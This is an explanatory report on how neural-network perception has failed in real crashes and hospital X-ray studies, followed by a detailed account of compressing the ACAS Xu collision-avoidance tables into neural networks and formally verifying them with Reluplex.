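On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB. This system was supposed to detect people, and its sensors picked her up when she was about 110 metres away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed:

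| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none yet |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
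| 1.2 | bicycle | into the SUV's path |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so this was not a failure of camera images. A camera-based system with the same design could fail in the same way, because the changing labels caused errors in the software that predicted her movement. Each time the label changed, that software ignored her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing, whatever the label. It treated an object without a history as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle with a short history would follow its lane. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which it expected to cross in front of the car.

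The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB, quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off, as KQED reported from the preliminary findings. Braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency would not have prevented the impact, but it would have made it less severe. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so the SUV would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact.

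The system logged no faults or diagnostic messages and was not designed to alert the operator, according to Connecticut Public (2018). The operator told investigators she had been watching the system's display, but Tempe police concluded she had been watching a television programme. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety oversight among the contributing factors.

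### Stationary cars at night

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E drivers ran into stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour, eight days apart, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which lets them take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

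In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the car stored five readings a second from the software that combines its camera and radar data. The first two, at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, show a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The next six show no vehicle, although at the car's recorded speed the nearest stopped car was about 51 metres away at the first of these readings and 19 metres away at the last. The stopped car first appears in the data 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5.

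The stopped car is visible in images saved from the forward camera, but the camera registered no threat at any point, and its checks for blockages and similar problems found nothing wrong. However, the log covers only the vehicle the system takes to be ahead in the same lane, so it may omit other objects that the sensors detected.

Better recognition alone might not have made the cruise control slow down. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) explains that Ford designed the system to ignore stationary objects detected at speeds of 62 mph or more, because the sensors can falsely detect such objects at long range and braking hard for something that isn't there is dangerous on a fast road. This rule reduces false alarms but also makes the system ignore real obstacles. The Philadelphia driver was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At the speed limit, the rule would not have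 applied, and she could have seen the stopped car for 7.9 seconds instead of about 5.

A second camera, pointed at the driver, also failed to prevent the Philadelphia crash. It recorded her as attentive, with high confidence, for the last five seconds before impact. Its saved image shows her facing forwards with a dark object in her hand near the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded she was probably using a phone. The camera may have measured the direction of her gaze correctly, but the software could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

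In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver-monitoring system warned the driver 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact that he was looking away. But brief glances at the road reset the system's timer, and he looked ahead for only about one of the last five seconds. The stopped car had been in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had avoided it.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash mainly to the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. NHTSA looked more closely at the sensors in its broader investigation, which it upgraded in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering about 129,000 cars. By then, the agency had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash among Ford vehicles with BlueCruise or related systems.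 Many of the drivers in the non-crash reports complained that cruise control had not slowed for stopped or slow traffic, so they had to brake hard themselves.

### Glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

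By March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, including that death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system also failed to detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated, or alerted the driver too late to react. The missing or late warning is arguably the more serious failure, because a driver can compensate for impaired cameras only if warned in time.

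Tesla began work on an update to this detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a newer way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that change or which cars had it.

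NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and it now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and requested the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA calls the defect "alleged" in the letter, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as continuing. The recall in that article's title covered about two million Teslas and concerned how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive, not whether the cameras were adequate.

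### X-rays from another hospital

A network that analyses X-rays doesn't control a vehicle, and a doctor usually sees the same image. Its failures are also easier to measure than a car's, because researchers can test it on stored images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do something similar, since one that the researchers trained to identify where an image came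 from was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions.

A pneumonia network trained on images from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that the rates were equal, and the network then performed about as well in Indiana as at its training hospitals. When they made the rates differ tenfold, performance rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. In two of their five comparisons, however, the network did not do significantly worse at the outside hospital.

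A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on images from the original sources but only about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. They were responding partly to text markers at the edges of the images and to how patients were positioned. The researchers add that testing at a new hospital may not expose such shortcuts, since the same misleading patterns may exist there too.

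Later work suggests that the problem persists, though usually in a milder form. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms tested on outside data. Performance fell for 81% of them, and for 24% it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that used patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. Correcting this at one hospital often did not make a network fair at another. All these studies measured performance on stored images, so they show that the networks made errors but not that any patient was harmed.

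### Runways and other aircraft

The evidence in aviation comes mostly from simulators. Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system that uses a neural network to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator under varied conditions. In some cases the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in some it left the runway. Retraining the network using these results removed several kinds of failure. Unlike the driving tests by Pei and Tian, these tests were closed-loop.

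Aircraft can also use cameras to detect other aircraft. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained for this task in simulation, with more weight given to the errors most likely to lead to a collision. The collision risk was 37% lower than with a network trained in the usual way. This comparison used simulated encounters, so it doesn't measure the risk of a real flight. The result suggests that much of ordinary training goes toward reducing errors that matter little for safety.

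No official investigation appears to have attributed an in-service aircraft accident to an error by a camera-based neural network. This is weak evidence that such networks are safe, because few aircraft depend on them.

### Natural scenes and incomplete records

None of these investigations or studies attributes the failure to someone deliberately altering an image, a sign or a camera. The people who died on the road were in or near the path of a crossing lorry, on foot, or at cars stopped in a traffic lane. Such scenes are rare for any one driver but occur every day on a large road network. The X-rays were ordinary too, and came from a different hospital. Laboratory attacks show what a determined person could do, but the failures documented so far resemble the tests with bad weather and odd angles far more than the sticker attacks.

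Crash records capture only some perception failures. When an attentive driver brakes in time, the failure leads to a complaint at most. Investigators therefore mostly see failures that happened to distracted or impaired drivers, which partly explains why their findings so often blame the driver. The NTSB also investigates only a handful of road crashes each year.

Manufacturers may not know about a crash either. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months later, and NHTSA believes that limits in the company's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The public sees even less. Hill and Parkinson (November 2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, pointed out how much the redactions in federal records conceal.

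Some incidents may also be recorded with the wrong cause. The driver who hit a parked police car in California in October 2026 reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on. The NTSB is investigating a driverless Waymo car that struck a student, who reported minor injuries, and has not determined whether perception contributed.

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how often these systems fail, because that also depends on how far people drive with them. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let the agency calculate a crash rate.

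## Why was a neural network proposed for ACAS Xu, and how well does it copy the original table?

Katz and colleagues explain that engineers developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) after mid-air collisions between commercial aircraft, and that all large commercial aircraft worldwide must now carry it. TCAS follows rules that people wrote by hand and tells pilots to climb or descend. Christensen and colleagues note that the current version, TCAS II, often raises false alarms, which add to pilots' workload.

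The intended successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer derived the alert rules by calculating which advice keeps the expected total penalty lowest. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. ACAS Xu can also advise left and right turns, and the neural networks copy only its table for turns.

### From costs to a table

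ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process. At each step, the encounter is in some state s, such as "intruder two miles ahead and closing", and the system takes an action a, which is an advisory. The model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′ and the cost C(s, a) of the current step. It assigns a high cost to a collision and a low cost to an alert. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters, such as the previous advisory.

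The expected cost of giving advisory a now, and the best advice from then on, is

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of J(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Because J appears on both sides, the computer solves the equation by repetition, a method called dynamic programming. It first sets J to the cost of a single step and puts those values into the right-hand side. The result accounts for one more step of the future, and the computer repeats this until it has looked far enough ahead.

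The system advises a turn when turning has a lower expected cost than flying on. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert has a cost of 50 (both numbers are invented). If the chance of a collision is 2% without a turn and 0.1% with one, the expected cost is 200 for flying on and 10 + 50 = 60 for turning, so the system advises a turn. If the chance without a turn is only 0.3%, the expected cost of flying on is 30, which is less than the cost of the alert alone, so the system gives no alert. Raising the cost of an alert gives fewer needless alerts but more collisions.

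ACAS Xu cannot determine the exact state because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect, so it considers several possible states sᵢ, each with a weight b(sᵢ), and picks the advisory with the lowest weighted sum of costs, Σ b(sᵢ) · J(sᵢ, a). When there are several intruders, it can add up the costs for each of them or use only the worst one. Both calculations need the costs of all five advisories, so a copy of the table that gave only the best advisory in each state would not be enough.

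### How large is the table?

The turn logic has seven inputs. The input ranges below are for the networks and come from MathWorks, which makes Matlab. The numbers of grid values come from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) and describe the tables in the published ACAS Xu standard.

| Input | Meaning | Range in the networks | Grid values in the standard |
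|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 41 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π | 39 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's | −π to π | 39 |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | nine fixed values | 10 |
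| a_prev | previous advisory | five advisories | 5 |

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the one it must avoid. The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns of 3 degrees per second).

The standard has a separate table for each previous advisory, and each table covers

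10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states.

Five tables contain about 449 million states in total, and with five costs for each state, they hold over 2.2 billion numbers. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* also gives a figure in the billions for the horizontal and vertical tables combined.

Papers on ACAS Xu give memory figures from hundreds of gigabytes down to 2 GB, mostly because they describe different tables. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) used an earlier table with 120 million states. Its 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each, or 3.23 GB as a file on disk. The designers had already shrunk that table by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly, so the original must have been about 430 GB, which accounts for the "hundreds of gigabytes". The figure of about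 4 GB is for the standard's finer grid. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) gives 2.2 billion costs at two bytes each, or 4.5 GB. Boniol and colleagues report 944 MB per table, or 4.7 GB for five.

*Towards Certification* gives the size of the 45 networks as 150 MB, whereas Katz and colleagues give less than 3 MB. The parameter count below supports the smaller figure, as does Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote *Towards Certification* and reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB.

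### Why a network?

An ordinary phone can hold 4 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a system that would run on existing equipment. Julian and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a table of less than 120 MB would fit on it. Christensen and colleagues report that even the latest versions of one widely known flight management computer have only 512 MB of memory.

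Simpler compression methods could not make the table small enough while keeping it accurate. Julian and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the inputs, but its typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores, so it was hardly better than always guessing the average. Decision trees, which sort each state through a chain of comparisons, gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states when limited to 100 MB. The 2016 paper also describes "origami" compression, which merges sections of the table that are similar or mirror images of each other. The most accurate version changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states but took up 812.6 MB, while the smallest took up 172.7 MB and changed it in 11.61%. A neural network with about 600,000 weights and biases needed 2.4 MB and changed the best advisory in about 2% of states.

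The case for a network was therefore economic, but using one replaced one certification problem with another. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had used neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics. The memory argument has since weakened, because Boniol and colleagues have stored the standard's exact advisories, though not their cost values, in about 12 MB.

### Training the copy

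The first network had all seven inputs and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. Training ran through the 120 million states 1,200 times and took four days on four graphics processors.

The usual loss for such a task is the squared difference between the network's score and the table's. Minimizing it makes the scores accurate on average but does not protect their order, and in many states the two best advisories have nearly the same score. Suppose the table gives weak left a score of 9 and weak right a score of 10, where lower is better. A network that gives 9.8 and 9.6 has small errors but wrongly advises weak right, while one that gives 8.2 and 10.4 has errors of the same size and correctly advises weak left.

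Julian and colleagues therefore made the loss asymmetric. If y is the table's cost for an advisory and ŷ the network's, the loss is

w · (ŷ − y)²

The weight w is normally 1. It increases to a larger number c when the network underestimates the cost of an advisory that isn't the best, and to 4c when it overestimates the cost of the best one. The factor of four compensates for there being four other advisories for each best one. In the example, both networks have an ordinary loss of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The new loss is still 0.80 for the second network but 2.72c for the first.

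With the asymmetric loss, the network kept the table's advisory in 90% to 94% of the states where the table called for a turn, compared with 72% to 74% with the ordinary loss. The asymmetric loss helped much less with the other advisories. In the 2016 tests, the best advisory changed in only 2.07% of states, but the two best advisories or their order changed in 23.83%. These changes in ranking matter in use because an advisory that is second-best in every possible state may still have the lowest weighted sum.

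### Forty-five small networks

The single network was small, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. The system may have to handle 30 intruders at once, with several possible states for each, so it needs hundreds of runs within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues tried deleting the connections with the smallest weights, but removing 60% of the connections doubled the errors and would not have saved enough time anyway.

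They solved the problem by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values). A computer runs only the network for the current combination, and that network takes the other five variables as inputs. This arrangement was 3% faster than the table.

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified, and that most later research uses, have six hidden layers of 50 nodes. The number of parameters (weights and biases) in one network is:

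- first hidden layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300
- the other five hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750
- output layer: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

Each network has 13,305 parameters, so all 45 have 598,725, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. The 2018 paper describes layers of 45 nodes instead, with about 11,000 parameters per network. Its simulation results may therefore come from slightly smaller networks than those in the later literature.

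### Collision risk in simulation

In its first test, which simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, the single network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. The 45 small networks did worse at first, which Julian and colleagues traced to two features of the table.

The first was a sudden jump in the cost of COC. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the table adds a penalty to COC so that the alert does not end too early. Just outside this region the cost may be about 0, and just inside it is at least 15. A ReLU network is a continuous function and has difficulty fitting such a step, and the attempt made it less accurate elsewhere too. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the computer add it to the network's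 output, using the distance d at the closest point:

dx = v_int · cos ψ − v_own,  dy = v_int · sin ψ

t = −ρ · (cos θ · dx + sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²)

d = √((ρ cos θ + t · dx)² + (ρ sin θ + t · dy)²)

For example, suppose an intruder is straight ahead and crossing at a right angle, with both aircraft flying at 500 feet per second. If the intruder starts 10,000 feet away, the aircraft are closest after 10 seconds, when they are about 7,070 feet apart, so there is no penalty. If it starts 5,000 feet away, they come within about 3,540 feet of each other, and the penalty applies.

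The second feature was a set of adjustments, called online costs, that ACAS Xu adds after reading the table. One of them penalizes COC and weak turns after a strong turn. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these adjustments often failed to change the network's answer when they would have changed the table's. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks, this time adding the online costs before determining the best advisory for the loss.

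They compared each version with an updated table in 10 million encounters. A reversal is a switch from one turn direction to the other, and a split is a COC advisory between two turn alerts in the same encounter.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Reversals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
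| Trained without the COC penalty | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table in this test, but the difference is too small to show that they were safer. If every encounter counted equally, the rates would mean 1,451 near mid-air collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, and a count of that size typically varies by about 38 through chance. This check is rough because the two systems may have faced the same encounters and the 2016 simulations weighted encounters by how likely they were. The first set of networks was clearly worse, with a rate about 25% higher than the table's.

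None of these rates measures the risk per flight. The encounters in the 2016 paper were mostly near misses, and the paper calls for further tests to find out whether the network would also raise fewer alerts in ordinary traffic. Tests on random encounters can also miss rare failures, such as the collisions that Bak and Tran later found under ideal conditions.

### The published standard

The tables changed after researchers had built these networks. On 17 December 2020, the US standards body RTCA published DO-386, the minimum operational performance standards for ACAS Xu. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same standard as ED-275. RTCA (2020) lists DO-386 as still active.

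EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020) covers the equipment, for aircraft with a wide range of sensors and performance. *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms, in one module that tracks other aircraft and another that resolves threats. The threat module has a vertical part for climbs and descents and a horizontal part for turns, according to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. The same statement says that Vol. II does not discuss how the designers optimised the lookup tables. *Towards Certification* treats the tables as part of the standard and requires a network to match them.

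ACAS Xu flew successfully in tests on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana in 2014, but as of late 2026 there is little public evidence that it is in routine service. Christensen and colleagues still call ACAS X a future system in 2026 and cite memory as a significant obstacle to its use. Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as certified and as the logic "used in operation", but do not name any aircraft that flies with them. No certified aircraft appears to use the neural networks.

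### A point-by-point comparison

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the standard's tables, one for each previous advisory. They counted separately how often the two agreed in states where the table gives COC and in states where it gives a turn:

| Network | Agreement where the table gives COC | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
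| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the networks perform worst in the states where a correct answer matters most for safety. They attribute this to the shape of the regions, since COC regions are large and uniform, whereas turn regions are narrow and have complicated boundaries. The comparison appears in a preprint that proposes a rival compression method, but the rates come from simple counting that anyone with the tables can repeat.

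The low figures are hard to reconcile with the 90% to 94% that the first large network achieved, and much of the difference may come from the tables. The networks are several years older than the standard and were almost certainly trained on a different version of the table. The 2016 table had 120 million states for 45 combinations of τ and previous advisory, or about 2.7 million for each, while the standard has about 9 million for each and a tenth value of τ. If the designers later moved the boundary between COC and a turn, a network that copied the old table perfectly would disagree with the new one all along that boundary. Boniol and colleagues do not describe how they matched ten values of τ to networks built for nine.

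A raw network trained without the COC penalty would give COC too often, but the missing penalty does not seem to explain the low agreement in turn states. The penalty applies only after a turn, and agreement in turn states is lowest for the first network, which presumably covers the case where the previous advisory was COC.

The 57% to 70% therefore measures how far the prototype differs from the current standard, not how well a network can copy the table it was trained on. Better evidence for that comes from the networks trained for *Towards Certification*. Christensen and colleagues report that two of them agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. But those are overall rates, and at distances above 10,000 feet, about 95% of the table's advisories are COC. With that mix, a network as poor in turn states as the first one above would still agree with the table 95.7% of the time overall.

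### What a disagreement costs

Counting disagreements treats them all alike. If the table advises strong left and the network weak left, the aircraft still turns the right way, but if the network gives COC, it doesn't turn at all. In a perfectly symmetrical head-on encounter, left and right are equally good, and the table's choice between them is arbitrary. A better measure would be the extra cost of the network's advisory according to the table:

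extra cost = J(s, network's advisory) − min over a of J(s, a)

Boniol and colleagues do not report this, although the tables contain the costs needed to calculate it. *Towards Certification* suggests that the result would vary greatly. At very short range, the costs of the different advisories are often nearly equal, which is one reason networks rank them wrongly there. But the same paper describes costs that jump from 0 to 15,000 as the distance falls below 5,000 feet, so a wrong advisory near such a jump could have a very high cost.

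The 2016 simulations give some indirect evidence that many disagreements with the original table do little to increase the risk of collision. The smallest origami table gave a different best advisory from the original in 11.61% of states, yet its rate of near mid-air collisions was almost the same, at 1.554 per 10,000 encounters against 1.546. Another version changed 5.98% of advisories and lowered the rate to 1.296. Both gave more alerts than the original, so some of their errors probably led to extra turns rather than collisions. The first 45 networks gave fewer alerts than the original table and had more near mid-air collisions.

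These are still averages over a chosen set of simulated encounters, and the point-by-point comparisons with the table do not cover the network's behaviour between grid points.

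## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

Katz and colleagues looked for proofs because image classifiers had failed and they worried that networks that steer aircraft might have similar faults. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out such faults. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepSafe* that a failed attack cannot rule them out either. Checking a fine grid of points also leaves gaps where the network may err.

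A proof is possible because a trained network is a known formula with fixed weights. A program can analyse that formula much as a person can use algebra to show that x² + 1 is always positive without trying any values of x.

### Stating the question

A verifier is a program that carries out formal verification. Given a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, it must either find an input in the region that produces a forbidden output or prove that there is none. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) call this the reachability problem, because the question is whether the network can reach those outputs from those inputs.

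Most verifiers expect both the region and the forbidden outputs as linear inequalities. For the property that the advisory must not be COC when a nearby intruder approaches from straight ahead, Katz and colleagues define the region, in feet, radians and feet per second, as

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960.

The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so a property that forbids COC is violated when the score for COC is no higher than any of the other four. This condition consists of four inequalities, which must all hold. A property that requires a particular advisory, such as strong right, is violated if any one of the other four scores lower, so the verifier has to check four cases separately.

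Local robustness, the usual property for images, means that small changes to an image must not alter its label. It can be split into separate questions, one for each wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues use this to prove weaker but still useful properties. For example, a proof might show that, within a given region of inputs, a car's network never mistakes a green traffic light for a red one, even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

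Someone still has to choose the region, and the correct label should be the same throughout it. Gopinath and colleagues therefore sort inputs with known labels into clusters, and keep dividing the clusters until each contains only one label. They then verify the network over the whole region each cluster covers. The known inputs make it plausible that the rest of the region has the same correct label, but the proof cannot confirm this.

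A proof may be of little use if it covers the wrong region. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) verified only the last layers of a network that reads handwritten digits. Those layers take as input features that earlier layers have extracted from the pixels. For one handwritten 6, no change of up to 0.2 per feature could alter the label, but a change of 0.3 could turn it into a 5. The proof for 0.2 applies to the features and does not establish how far the pixels can change before the label does.

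### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and searching for a forbidden output is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Some earlier work relied on this by choosing input regions so small that no ReLU switched, but such regions may contain very few of the inputs a property covers.

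Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They describe the output as always equal to the input, but their equations give the absolute value of x. The second term would need a minus sign for the output to equal the input. In their example, x is between 0 and 1, so x and its absolute value are the same.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off. In this network, only two combinations matter, because the first ReLU is on when x is positive and the second is on when x is negative. In general, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these may be impossible in a given region, but the verifier has to establish this.

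Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a correct guess is quick to check, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly. Such a method would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

The proof shows how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "p or q or r", all of which must hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes the value of a clause:

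1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

The value of a clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. To negate a variable p, the network computes 1 − p. The last layer adds up the values of the n clauses, and the sum is n only if every clause is true. A fast verifier that could find an input with an output of n would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

A real network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. To exclude these, Katz and colleagues add a check to each input x, where ε is a very small number:

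max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

The proof requires the check's output to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed, so the check excludes nothing. Requiring at least ε/2 would exclude the middle values. Sälzer and Lange accept the proof's conclusion but repair this step, along with a gap in the argument that a correct guess can be checked quickly.

The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are on. The proof works by guessing these instead of the input, which leaves a linear program. For networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, the problem can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network. Limiting the number of layers doesn't help, because the problem is still NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

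NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular property of an ACAS Xu network may not be hard to prove. Katz and colleagues hoped they would never need to examine most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex combines ReLUs with the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The simplex method adjusts a set of variables until they satisfy every equation and every bound. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables: b for the weighted sum that goes in and f for the value that comes out. For the small network, the linear equations are

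b₁ = x,  b₂ = −x,  y = f₁ + f₂

and the ReLUs add two conditions, f₁ = max(0, b₁) and f₂ = max(0, b₂). Reluplex stores the equations in a table called the tableau, using three extra variables that measure how far each equation is from holding:

a₁ = b₁ − x,  a₂ = b₂ + x,  a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

The upper and lower bounds of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 0, so the original equations must hold in any solution. The algorithm calculates the variables on the left, called basic variables, from those on the right. It can change a variable on the right directly, in a step called an update. To change one on the left, it first rearranges an equation to swap that variable with one on the right, in a step called a pivot.

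Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0, and Reluplex fixes one violation at a time, even if doing so causes another:

| Change | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
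| raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Raising y to 0.5 also raises a₃ to 0.5, outside its bounds. Because a₃ is a basic variable, Reluplex first pivots by rewriting the equation for a₃ as f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. It then sets a₃ back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. Reluplex handles the later violations of linear equations with the same kind of pivot. In the final assignment, x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, so the answer is yes. If outputs in that range were forbidden, x = 0.5 would be the counterexample.

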